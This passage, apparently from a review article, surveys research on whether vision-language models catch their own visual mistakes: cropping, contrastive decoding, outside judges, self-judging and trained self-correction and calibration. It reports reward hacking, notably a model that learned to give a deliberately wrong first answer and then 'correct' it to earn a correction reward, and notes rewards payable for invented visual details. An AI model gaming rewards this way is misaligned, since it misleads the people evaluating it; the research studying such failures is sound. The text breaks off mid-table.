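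The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once, but on average they were consistently right on only 86% of families. Kelly and colleagues see this as a gap in reliability, meaning that the models have an ability but don't show it every time. If they are right, the remaining errors are slips that repetition could reduce.

The family scores are consistent with both random errors and errors the model repeats every time, and asking again would help only with the random ones. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, all four answers in a family will be right 89% of the time. If the model instead always misses the same 16 prompts, about 3% of the total, and each belongs to a different family, it will get perfect scores on 120 of the 136 families, or 88%, and still get at least one prompt right in every family.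 Both figures are close to the observed 86%.

On the exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved it far less than it improved text and symbolic tasks. We would expect this if longer reasoning mostly reworks what the model first took from the image. But the experiment varied the overall amount of reasoning, so it didn't isolate the effect of self-checking.

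On harder pictures, even the best models get many questions wrong on every one of several attempts. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that were too easy for models. Eight models tried each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 65.6% of all questions and 27.5% of counting questions correctly at least once.

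GPT-6 Astra missed about a third of the questions three times in a row, and nearly three quarters of the counting questions. These repeated misses don't by themselves show that its errors are systematic, because independent tries could produce them too. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try at every question would miss 34% of them three times in a row, and for counting, a 10% chance on each try would be enough to explain the result. Whether the wrong answers were the same each time matters as much as how many there were, because a repeated wrong count would look like confirmation to a user who would at least have been warned by three different ones.

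## Checks that bring in new evidence

If a model miscounts the caps in a photo every time, asking it again will produce another wrong count. A check has a better chance of catching the error if it gives the model new information, such as an enlarged part of the photo, a damaged copy to compare with the original, or another model's count.

### Enlarging the doubtful parts

Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, designed a procedure for deciding when and where a model should look more closely. It requires no training, and they tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

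1. The model answers the question.
2. A program calculates an uncertainty score u, a weighted average of four signals: the entropy of the answer's words (30%), how widely attention spreads over the image (25%), disagreement among repeated answers (25%) and the share of hedging words such as "possibly" (20%).
3. If u is above 0.3, the program finds regions that got little attention while the model wrote the doubtful claim, and enlarges them by 1.5 and 2 times.
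4. The model answers a narrow question about each crop, such as whether it shows a fork.
5. Fixed rules keep, change or soften the original claim, and the program recalculates u. It stops when u drops below 0.3 or levels off, or after three rounds.

Their main example is a photo of a parking lot. The model first counts 12 cars and finally 21, while its uncertainty, u, falls from 0.52 to 0.27. Sanogo and Ardiccioni call this an improvement in accuracy, but they don't give the true number of cars. If there were 14, the first count was much closer. Overlapping crops could easily make a model count the same car twice. The two uncertainty values are also identical to the paper's averages for the hardest POPE questions (yes-or-no questions about objects), so they may not describe this photo.

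A lower uncertainty score would not prove that the count is better. On those POPE questions, average uncertainty fell by 48%, but the error rate fell by only about a fifth, from 24.1% to 19.4%. The score can also rise when an answer becomes more honest. In one example, the model changes "The car is black" to a statement that the car is dark, possibly black or dark blue, and the hedging words increase u.

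The accuracy gain on POPE, from 75.9% to 80.6%, came with fewer "yes" answers. Half of the objects asked about are present, so the reported figures imply that the model confirmed 42% of absent objects before the procedure and 26% after it, but also that its confirmations of present objects fell from 94% to 87%. These estimates are rough, because the F1 scores in the same table don't quite fit them. Without enlargement, the procedure still reached 78.1%, so the closer view accounts for about half of the gain. The full procedure took about 8 seconds per question instead of 3.

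### What a crop adds

Models often shrink large photos to limit the number of visual tokens, so a crop from the original file can contain detail that the model never received. But a crop also removes the surroundings and, when enlarged, spreads the same detail over more tokens. A cap in the photo that covers four visual tokens covers 64 when enlarged four times per side.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They collected 2,753 errors by three open models that a correctly placed crop fixed, then tested whether weaker interventions would also fix them. When the first image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the correct region using only the pixels the model had already received fixed 47–73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%.

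Giving the model its old visual tokens for the right region again fixed only 4–19% of errors. Ge and colleagues also found that answers based on reused tokens were more often confidently wrong. This may explain why "let me look again" achieves so little. Much of the benefit of a crop comes from encoding the region again, which gives the language model different visual tokens even when the pixels are the same.

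Some detail was missing, however. At the same resolution, between 6% and 32% of the errors required pixels from the original file, whatever the magnification, and text was affected most. Cropping cannot recover detail that the original file lacks, as in a badly blurred photo.

Ge and colleagues took the right region from the benchmarks' labels. When the models had to choose the region themselves from the shrunken image, their crops covered the target for only 19–62% of questions, and 33–78% of the fixable errors remained. Finding the right region often requires the detail that the model failed to see.

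How much a crop helps depends on what it shows, and a crop can also be too tight. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) reports that on questions about object attributes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.4% without a crop, 71.4% with a random one and 85.2% with a well-chosen one. On questions about objects' relative positions, it scored 80.3% with the crop chosen by the paper's method, but 72.4% with a tight crop around the labelled objects, because the tight crop removed the surroundings.

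### Models that choose their own crops

Some models can request crops of a photo while they reason. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six such models with and without this ability. They then replaced every crop a model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the photo. The table shows accuracy on VStar, a set of questions about small details in large photos.

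| | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes did equally well whatever the crops showed. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B often noticed that a crop wasn't what they had requested and asked for more, frequently until they reached the limit. Part of their collapse in accuracy therefore comes from not answering at all, but their accuracy stayed well below normal even when Wang and colleagues forced a final answer. Unlike Roxanne's readings of her fuel gauge, crops give these two models a check that can turn up a problem.

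Wang and colleagues also replaced single crops with random ones and measured how much more probability each model assigned to the right answer than to the most likely wrong one. On average, DeepEyes's own crops increased this lead by 0.41, and random crops increased it by 0.36. So most of DeepEyes's added confidence came from the act of cropping rather than from what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.20 and 0.001.

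They class 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts at VStar questions as "Calling Without Looking". That label is too harsh for a check, because it covers every attempt where the model already strongly favoured the right answer before its first crop. A check should confirm right answers, and the important question is whether the crop would have changed a wrong answer.

*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the image crops a model requests are needed and used. A crop is needed if it makes the right answer more probable than answering immediately would. It is used if it makes the right answer more probable than random patches would. Between 36% and 87% of the crops requested by existing models failed at least one of these tests, depending on the model and benchmark.

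Peng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for crops that pass both tests and a small penalty for all others. The model scored 89.5% on VStar, compared with 80.1% for a version rewarded only for right answers, although both requested about 1.8 crops per question. In a separate test, they stopped each model after its first crop. Seeing the crop raised the first model's accuracy by 6.8 points over answering immediately, but did not improve the other version's accuracy. This is good evidence that training can make a model use what it sees in a crop.

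Even then, looking closely doesn't guarantee a right answer. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got wrong, with or without crops, after training with a cropping tool. The model requested no crop for 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of these, the researchers judged that it should have requested one in 82. For the 99 questions where it did crop, the crop missed the target 52 times, showed enough for a person to answer 37 times, and left the detail too hard to make out 10 times. Showing the right object is therefore a weak test of whether a crop helped, although *CodeV* (2025) counts a right answer as faithful if any of its crops contains the object.

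Some of the benefit may not need the crop. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) describes models trained to write crop requests without receiving any image. They did as well as models that received the crops on average across all the benchmarks, and scored at most about one point lower on any single benchmark. This is compatible with Mini-o3's collapse, because a model that has learned to rely on crops may fail when they are wrong, even if another model can learn to manage without them. Ma and colleagues likewise found that at least 70% of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when the model had no tool.

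All these tests concern cropping. Peng and colleagues note that their method doesn't yet extend to tools that return text or structured output, such as a program that reads a label or measures an angle. If such a tool has its own recognition system, it also adds a second reading of the image, which can have its own errors.

### Comparing the photo with a damaged copy

A damaged copy contains less information about the scene than the original, but it can show how much an answer depends on the photo. Contrastive decoding, which supplied one of the votes in Du and colleagues' method, is meant to correct answers by raising the scores of words that become less likely when the photo is damaged. The best-known version adds noise to the image. Others change the instructions, as *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes, or keep only the least informative visual tokens. *ClearSight* (2025) identifies two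 drawbacks, which are that the model has to process a second image and that subtracting the language prior makes the text less coherent.

The correction doesn't seem to work as intended. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested it with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. Among the questions the model had answered "yes", they checked whether the correction lowered the score of "yes" when the object was absent. With the noised copy, it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes".

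This happens because noise makes the model lean towards "no". Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2 with the photo and trails it by 1 with the noised copy. At its usual strength, the correction adds the difference between the two leads, so the new lead is 2 + (2 − (−1)) = 5. On average, the correction pushed the model towards "yes" by 3.3 when the object was absent and 3.6 when it was present, so it barely distinguished the two cases (AUROC 0.52). The misleading-instruction and reduced-token versions reached AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.69, but neither would correct many wrong answers.

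Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with the same number for every question. This gave 86.9% accuracy, better than all three contrastive methods and the uncorrected model's 85.5%. They apparently chose the number that scored best on these same questions, which gave it an advantage, but it contained no information about any image. The apparent benefit of contrastive decoding on POPE may therefore come from changing how readily the model says "yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already argued that contrastive decoding's gains on this benchmark were misleading.

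The results for free descriptions are similar. When LLaVA-1.5-7B chose each word with some randomness, 57.4% of its descriptions contained an invented object, and contrastive decoding with noise left this at 57.2%. Always choosing the most probable word reduced it to 50.0% and required no second image.

A damaged copy of the photo can still help measure confidence. Masking, described earlier, does this with some success when the photo contradicts the language prior, but it can't detect when a model looks at the right part of the photo and misreads it.

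### Asking another model

An outside judge can have a different vision encoder and different training, so it may catch an error that the first model makes every time. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B or 7B answer a question and InternVL3, a model from another family, judge the answer. The judge received the image, the question and the answer, and replied "yes" or "no". After a "no", the first model tried again. Judges ranging from 2 to 38 billion parameters improved both models' accuracy on questions about photos, science and tables, and larger judges generally improved it more.

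Zhu and colleagues conclude that checking works better when the judge is more capable. But a judge of 38 billion parameters may be able to answer the question itself, and when there are only two options, its "no" reveals its answer. They don't report how accurately the judges answer the questions on their own, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from checking and how much from consulting a better model. More interestingly, their report of consistent gains implies that a small judge can help a larger model, which is more likely to happen because it makes different mistakes than because it is more capable.

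Different models can make the same mistakes, however. The leading models that Vo and colleagues tested mostly gave the familiar answer about altered pictures, and a judge with the same expectation would have approved it. An outside judge also requires more compute, and the largest one in this experiment was about 13 times the size of the smaller model it checked.

### Training a model to be its own judge

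Zhu and colleagues trained the answering model to judge its own answers so that they wouldn't need a second model. It evaluates each answer using five prompts, including whether the answer is correct, whether visible evidence supports it, whether it fits the whole scene and whether it contains a mistake. The average probability of "yes" becomes a reliability score s. The model accepts the answer if s is at least 0.5 and otherwise tries again, up to three attempts in total.

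The training uses questions with known answers. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each prompt's probability p of "yes" incurs the penalty

−z · log p − (1 − z) · log(1 − p)

The average s gets the same penalty, plus a small penalty of (s − z)², as in the Brier score. Both penalties favour scores that match the actual chance of being right. In one example, the model reads a percentage from a table as 1.39% and gives that answer a score of 0.27. Its second answer, 2.52%, gets 0.44, and its third, the correct 3.14%, gets 0.82.

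Across five benchmarks, the 3B model averaged 55.1% without checking, 57.5% with an untrained self-check and 63.1% after training. The corresponding figures for the 7B model were 60.5%, 63.6% and 68.6%. The training also included reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, so part of the gain may come from better answers rather than better judging. Zhu and colleagues list results for reinforcement learning alone, but these match the untrained models' results to two decimal places on every benchmark. Such a match is hardly plausible, and the reported figures may be a copy of the baseline.

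They justify the use of several prompts with a formula. If the error of each prompt has variance σ² and the errors have correlation ρ, the average over K prompts has an expected squared error of at most

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If σ² is the variance of one prompt's estimate, the average over five prompts has a variance of 0.2σ² when their errors are uncorrelated, but 0.84σ² when the correlation is 0.8. The formula also assumes that each prompt's estimate is right on average. If the same language prior misleads the model under all five prompts, this assumption is false, and averaging won't remove the error they share.

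After training, the 3B model correctly chose whether to accept or retry an answer 77.5% of the time, up from 68.9% with the untrained check. On science questions it chose correctly 86.1% of the time, but 83.2% of its final answers were correct, so accepting every answer would have done almost as well. Zhu and colleagues don't report an ECE or AUROC for s, so the calibration of s remains unknown.

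### When self-verification is really done by another system

One way to tell whether a model is checking itself is to consider what it could still do if the other systems were switched off when the model is in use. Zhu and colleagues' trained model could still judge its answers, even though it learned to do so from labels. Their earlier set-up would have no judge without InternVL3, and Du and colleagues' voting procedure would lose most of its benefit without Gemini.

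Other methods rely partly on the model under test and partly on outside components. In Liu and colleagues' method, Claude writes the check questions, but the model under test gives all the visual answers. Sanogo and Ardiccioni describe their method as free of external models, but they suggest using a separate text encoder to compare repeated answers, and a program chooses the crops.

If a second model acting as judge catches most of the errors, a 90% accuracy rate among accepted answers measures the two models' combined performance. A user who runs the first model alone has no reason to expect 90% accuracy.

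## Training models to catch their own visual errors

Zhu and colleagues trained a model to judge its own finished answers, so it no longer needed an outside judge. Other groups train models to catch errors while writing an answer, or to give an answer, check it and answer again. What a model learns depends on what the training rewards. Most of this training rewards right answers, which a model can sometimes reach without using the image.

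### Marking doubtful phrases

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents REVERSE, a method that adds three symbols to a model's vocabulary. One marks the start of a phrase, and the other two mark its end, one for phrases supported by the image and one for unsupported phrases.

To teach the symbols, they took the 665,000 conversations about images used to train LLaVA-1.5 and added false versions of the answers. The resulting 1.3 million samples contain 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million false ones. Simple rules produced most of the false answers, for example by changing "yes" to "no", and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the longer answers. In an example from Wu, Lee and colleagues' conference slides, "The back of the bus features an advertisement" becomes "The back of the bus features a window". The false answer stops right after the "unsupported" symbol. Training teaches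 the model to produce that symbol but not the false words before it, so the model doesn't practise the error.

Some of these labels are probably wrong, because the prompt for GPT-4o-mini contains the question and the answer but no image, and many buses have a rear window.

When the trained model is in use, a program removes the symbols before the user sees the text, and does the following:

1. Each time the model closes a phrase, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the "unsupported" symbol along the way.
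2. If that probability is above a threshold, the program deletes the text back to the end of the last supported phrase. The model tries again with more randomness and with a hint in the prompt that names the doubtful phrase.
3. If ten attempts fail, the program goes back to the previous sentence boundary.
4. After fifty failed attempts it returns the text with a warning.

In the bus example, the "unsupported" symbol gets a probability of 0.87 after "a window". The model backs up and writes "an advertisement" instead, and the symbol's probability is then about zero.

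The usual threshold is far lower than in that example. For LLaVA models it is 0.003, so the model rewrites a phrase even when it gives the symbol only a 0.3% chance. The number therefore triggers rewrites but can't be used as a measure of confidence. Training a model to state its confidence accurately is a separate task.

### What a lower threshold gives up

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, the benchmark of image descriptions.

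| | Invented share of objects mentioned | Descriptions with an invented object | Share of real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Trained, no backtracking | 7.2% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| Backtracking at 0.003 | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| Backtracking at 0.0003 | 4.0% | 10.2% | 26.9% |

The second row is a good control because it uses the same trained model with the check switched off. If the number of real objects mentioned is proportional to coverage, backtracking at 0.003 had a modest but selective effect, removing about 19% of the invented objects and 2% of the real ones.

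Lowering the threshold to 0.0003 removed another two thirds of the invented objects, along with nearly half of the real ones. Mentioning half as many objects would by itself remove about half of the invented ones, so much of the improvement in the last row comes from mentioning fewer objects.

On HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke invented answers, the model's caution has a different drawback. LLaVA's accuracy on questions that were visually difficult but answerable fell from 39.5% to 31.5% at the usual threshold and 18.7% at the lower one. When the picture didn't contain enough information to answer, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 26.9% and 58.8% respectively, but a follow-up prompt contributed to these gains. When REVERSE produced an empty reply, the system asked the model to point out false premises or missing information, which more or less told it what was wrong with the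 question.

The alarm is only weakly informative, despite the claim in the slides that hallucinations are hard to prevent but not hard to detect. On AMBER it went off in 63% of descriptions, although only 36% contained an invented object before backtracking. So in at least two in five of the descriptions where it went off, the benchmark found no invented object, though some of these may have had a wrong colour or another error that the benchmark doesn't count. In descriptions where the alarm didn't go off, 5.1% of the objects were invented. The overall average of 7.2% implies a rate of about 8.4% where it did.

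REVERSE also brought no improvement on yes-or-no questions. LLaVA scored 85.9 on POPE with and without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues explain that a one-word answer leaves little room for rewriting. But a working error detector should help most on these questions, since detecting that a "yes" is wrong also gives the right answer. The result suggests that the learned symbol adds little to the information the model already used to answer.

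### Rewarding attention to the image

REVERSE trains the model on labels for individual phrases. Most other methods use reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. But rewarding right answers can teach a model to write "let me check the image" without checking it. Similarly, the older model in the Look-Back experiments learned to leave its checking section empty.

In *Look Again, Think Slowly*, Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to reward a model for looking at the image. They first train their model, Reflection-V, on examples made from exchanges between two other models. A language model with no access to the image works on a problem and queries a vision-language model for details as needed. The researchers keep only problems that took more than one round of questions, and a language model then merges each exchange into one chain of thought. The resulting examples refer back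 to the image repeatedly, whereas the usual method writes one caption and reasons from that.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, each right answer earns an extra reward in proportion to

attention to the image in the second half of the reasoning / attention to the image in the first half

Only correct answers earn the extra reward, which is meant to keep the model's attention to the image from fading. In the models that Jian and colleagues examined, that attention fell to 20–30% of its initial level after about 300 tokens. But the reward is the ratio of attention in the second half of the response to attention in the first, so a model can also raise it by paying less attention to the image in the first half.

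Because the training rewards attention, high attention in the trained model is weak evidence that the method works. A second test is better. Jian and colleagues let the model write part of its reasoning, removed the visual tokens and measured how much its prediction of the next token changed. They used the Hellinger distance between the predictions p and q, with and without the image:

H(p, q) = √(½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

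The distance is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If "black" has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.5 without it, and "navy" has the rest, the distance is about 0.32.

This dependence on the image declined more slowly in Reflection-V than in its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or in OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model built on the same base. So Reflection-V does use the image later in its reasoning. The test doesn't show whether it catches errors when it does so, because a word can depend on the image and still be wrong. The comparison also lacks the most useful control, a version of Reflection-V trained without the attention reward.

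### Rewarding a reflection that sounds visual

In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model's reflections for adding new information from the image, which they call information gain. They sample eight answers to each question and pay special attention to questions the model gets right only some of the time, since its errors on those questions are the ones a second look might fix. The model then re-examines its reasoning, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in a right answer as training examples.

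The weakness is in the reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 0.6 and an approved reflection earns 0.4, but the judge that approves reflections is Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that, according to its instructions, can't see the image. It has to decide from the text alone whether a reflection shows an attempt to look again and adds new details from the picture. "Upon re-examining the image, I notice a blue dustpan" can therefore earn the 0.4 even if the dustpan is red or there is no dustpan in the image.

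In one of the paper's examples, the problem gives a chord of length 10 in a circle and asks for the diameter. After reinforcement learning, the model wrongly takes the radius to be 5 and answers 5√2. In its reflection, it says it has re-examined the image and confirms a right angle. It then calculates a diameter of 10, remarks that the actual length is 10√2 because of the right angle, and gives that as its answer. The answer is right, but Lv and colleagues describe the reasoning as broken and contradictory. A reward for right answers would be the same for this response as for a real correction. A further round of training on selected examples fixed this case.

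Lv and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the reflections use the image. The model's attention to the image rises during the reflections, as it did in Look-Back and VisualSwap. The reflections are also harder for the model to predict than those of a rival method, with an average entropy of 1.08 against 0.66. Lv and colleagues take this as a sign of new visual evidence, though an invented detail would also be hard to predict.

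### Rewarding a corrected answer

A third approach has the model answer, reflect and answer again, then rewards the reflection based on whether each answer was right. In *SRPO*, Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) first trained models on 10,000 example reflections, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote after being given the model's first attempt and the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.5 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0.25 when a right answer stays right, 0 when a wrong answer stays wrong, and −0.25 when a right answer becomes wrong. There are also smaller rewards for format and length.

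Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found a way that a reward of this kind can fail. Their reward gave 1.0 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and 0.75 for two right answers. After about 200 training steps, the model began to give a wrong first answer even after reasoning correctly, and then "correct" it, so the training would have looked very successful to anyone counting corrections.

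Ding and colleagues attribute this reward to SRPO, but SRPO as published also gives half a point for a right first answer. With that half point, two right answers earn 0.75 and a faked error followed by a correction earns only 0.5, so the reward doesn't encourage faking. The failure therefore shows a risk of this type of reward more than a problem with SRPO itself.

The simplest reward, one point for a right final answer, didn't teach the model to correct itself either. The first and second attempts had nearly identical accuracy throughout training. One reason is that the model has almost no successful corrections to learn from. When Ding and colleagues added "Wait" to the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it changed 0.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong.

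Rollout augmentation creates the missing examples. The model writes eight responses to a question, each with a first and a second attempt. Any first attempt can be paired with any second one, which gives 64 combinations, and training uses 16 responses with a balance of good and bad outcomes. In the first stage of training, the model learns only from the second attempt, so it can't learn from the reward to get the first one wrong.

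Recombining attempts works around the faking, but it also changes what the model learns. The model wrote the second attempt in each recombined pair without seeing the first, so the pair shows a fresh solution after a wrong one. This is closer to answering again than to checking, and it can't show the model how to find the mistake in an answer.

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) try to teach the model which part of its answer to change. They cut a good solution at a random step and have the model finish it from a copy of the image with added noise, which usually gives a worse ending. They then train the model to prefer the original ending and to rewrite the worse one into it. Du and colleagues also trained on noised images, but to change a model's confidence. In a later stage without labels, Sherlock corrects its own answer three times, and if the three results agree, the last becomes the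 good example for training. An error that the model makes every time would pass this filter.

In the paper's opening example, a model is asked whether the left of two circles in an optical illusion is smaller. It writes that they are identical in size but then answers "Yes". The corrected version answers "No". The model had already read the picture correctly, so rereading its own text would have been enough to catch the mistake.

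### How much of the gain comes from checking

All these methods add training data, extra steps or a stronger teacher, so a gain over the untrained model may not come from learning to catch errors. The table therefore compares each method with the closest controls available. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over five to eight benchmarks.

| | Control | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 7B | same questions, reasoning from captions | 4.3 |
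| | same training without the attention reward | 1.2 |
| Lv and colleagues, 7B | none without the reflection reward | unknown |
| Wan and colleagues, 7B | ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.7 |
| | same training without the reward for useful reflections | 1.5 |
| Ding and Zhang, 11B | ordinary training on the same 20,000 examples | 2.4 |
| Ding and colleagues, 8B | ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.0 |

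The rewards for looking or reflecting add one to two points where a control isolates them. Most of the remaining gain comes from better examples. In SRPO, leaving out the reflections written by o4-mini lowered average accuracy from 53.5% to 51.2%, and the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline in the table was also trained without them. Reflection-V's caption-based control is fairer, but a single caption leaves out details that repeated questions would bring up. Reflection-V's better results may therefore come partly from more complete descriptions of the images rather than from the habit of returning to them.

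Two comparisons test more directly whether the second attempt helps. Wan and colleagues trained a model to think twice without reflecting in between, and it averaged 50.3%, barely above the 49.8% of ordinary reinforcement learning. So the reflections, or the training examples that came with them, help more than extra length alone would. In Sherlock, three rounds of correction raised average accuracy from 64.1% to 65.4%, while a majority vote over eight fresh answers reached 65.1%. Correction took half as much time as voting, but the accuracy alone gives little reason to think the model had found its errors rather than simply tried again.

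The evidence for SRPO, Sherlock and rollout augmentation is mainly benchmark accuracy. That doesn't show whether a model used the image, because some of the benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, contain questions that can be answered without it.

### Checking the caption as well as the answer

Training can test perception and answers separately if correct answers are a poor guide to correct perception. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, have a model write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. Two outside programs check the caption. One, FG-CLIP, measures how well the caption matches the image, and the other reads any text in the image and compares it with the caption. The second check counts for more when text covers more of the image.

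The model then trains only on its own responses that have both an approved caption and a correct answer. Once this stops helping, the researchers add questions where the caption was approved but the answer was wrong. The model tries these again with its caption in the prompt, and any correct answers go into the training data.

In an unusually clean control, the researchers ran the first stage twice with LLaVA-1.5-7B, once keeping every response with a correct answer and once keeping only those that also had an approved caption. Adding the caption requirement raised accuracy from 49.8% to 60.7% on language questions, which mostly involve images full of text, and from 62.4% to 69.5% on common-sense questions about everyday scenes. These gains are much larger than any in the table above, although LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with a lot of room to improve. With the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, the full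 method beat ordinary training on the answers by only about two points on the same two kinds of question.

This is the best reply to the objection, because an answer guessed correctly from a false caption no longer counts as a success. But FG-CLIP gives one score to a whole caption, so a caption that calls a navy cap black may score almost as well as a correct one. The outside programs also run only during training. The model learns to describe images more accurately before it reasons, but the method doesn't teach it to check a description it has already written.

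### Errors and images outside the training data

If a model has learned only to express doubt, it should do no better on kinds of error it wasn't trained on. Reflection-V scored 53.9% on HallusionBench, the test built around misleading images, up from 49.5% for its base model. Three other reasoning models from the same family scored lower than the base model, between 41.7% and 47.8%. Reflection-V's gain is encouraging, though a general improvement in reading images would also produce it.

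Other evidence of transfer is thinner than it looks:

- Sharma and colleagues report 60.1% on the part of HallusionBench that involves text, against 55.2% for the best rival method, and 36.5% against 33.8% on science questions from another benchmark. The percentages fit tests of 143 and 148 questions, which would make the leads seven questions and four.
- Wan and colleagues describe physics, chemistry and biology as new subjects for their model. But their list of training data includes MMK12, the collection that supplied the test questions, and PhyX, a set of physics problems.
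- Lv and colleagues gained 7.4 points on VStar, the questions about small details in large photos, after training on about 20,000 examples from the dataset of the same name.

A more direct test would swap the image or insert a false statement into the trained model's reasoning, as Lyu and colleagues did after fine-tuning on planted errors. The published results for the methods here are mainly benchmark scores. Ding and Zhang planted errors in the reasoning of two earlier models, and on 1,000 mathematical questions, each model produced text reconsidering its reasoning only about 100 times. In those cases, LLaVA-CoT reached the right answer 28% of the time and VL-Rethinker 64%.

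The largest model any of these groups trained has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Outsiders can't train the leading closed models in these ways, so how those models would respond is unknown. A larger model might have more visual ability for the training to bring out, or it might simply be better at finding ways to earn the reward.

The training images are also mostly everyday photos, charts and school problems. Wu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack questions with false premises or too little information, and Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they covered few kinds of dataset. Medical scans and badly blurred or darkened photos remain largely untested. Training a model to find a new detail at every second look could lead it to report details that a blurred photo doesn't show.

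## Whether stated confidence reflects what the model saw and checked

The fourth premise of the argument for self-checking is that a model's confidence changes with the result of its check. In the earlier example, a model that reports 94% after a pass and 64% after a failure is calibrated, while one that reports 90% either way doesn't use the result. Most users see only the model's stated confidence, so the premise depends on what affects that number.

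A user can't tell from a single confidence score, such as "6 out of 10", whether to doubt the model's algebra or its reading of a diagram.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration, a training method that Xiao and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, asks the model for two numbers. The model describes the image, reasons, answers and writes a short analysis of how sure it is. It then gives one score from 0 to 10 for what it saw and another for its reasoning. Dividing by ten gives v and r, and the overall confidence c is their harmonic mean:

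c = 2vr / (v + r)

Xiao and colleagues combine the visual score v and the reasoning score r using the harmonic mean because the lower score affects it more, and good reasoning from an invented description is of little use. If v is 0.2 and r is 0.9, the combined confidence c is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

The two scores are not probabilities, though. If v and r are both 0.9, c is also 0.9. But a model that reads 90% of images correctly, and reasons correctly from 90% of those readings, gets both steps right only 81% of the time. Lucky answers from misread images may bring its accuracy somewhat closer to 90%. The scores are more useful as a hint about whether an error came from reading the image or from reasoning about it.

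The training uses reinforcement learning on 12,000 questions with known answers. Each response earns

R = z − 2(c − z)² − 0.4(v − s)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term is the Brier penalty. The last term pulls the visual score v towards s, a stand-in for whether the description of the image is correct.

The weight of 2 creates an odd incentive. Leaving out the last term, a model with a chance p of being right that honestly reports c = p expects to earn

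p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

The honest model's expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With a weight of 1, its expected reward would be p², and this incentive would disappear. The models don't seem to have learned to answer wrongly on purpose. On MathVision, the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL solved only 17% of the problems, and the trained version solved 48%.

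### A stand-in for a correct reading

The training data don't show whether a description is correct, so Xiao and colleagues estimate it from the model itself. They compute two averages over the words of the description:

D = average of KL(p with the image ‖ p with a masked image)

H = average entropy of p with the image

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The masked image has 80% of its patches hidden at random. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two averages combine into

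S = log D − log H

S is high when the description depends heavily on the picture and the model has little doubt about each word. A program then compares S with the scores of the other descriptions in the same training batch and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

s = σ((S − batch mean) / batch standard deviation)

This grades each description relative to the others. An average description gets 0.5, and one a standard deviation above average gets 0.73, whether the model misreads one picture in ten or nine in ten. Training on s can therefore teach the visual score to rank descriptions by trustworthiness, but not to reflect how often they are true. Only the Brier penalty on c, which has five times the weight, ties the scores to accuracy.

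To test the stand-in, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 captions written by the 4B model. Captions Gemini judged correct scored higher than those it judged incorrect in about three of four comparisons (AUROC 0.746). That is good for a signal that needs no labels, but Gemini is itself a vision-language model, so some of its judgments may be wrong.

### How much the visual score adds

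The table shows averages over thirteen benchmarks for the 4B model. The second row shows RLCR, an existing method that uses the Brier score to train one overall confidence number.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| One score (RLCR) | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
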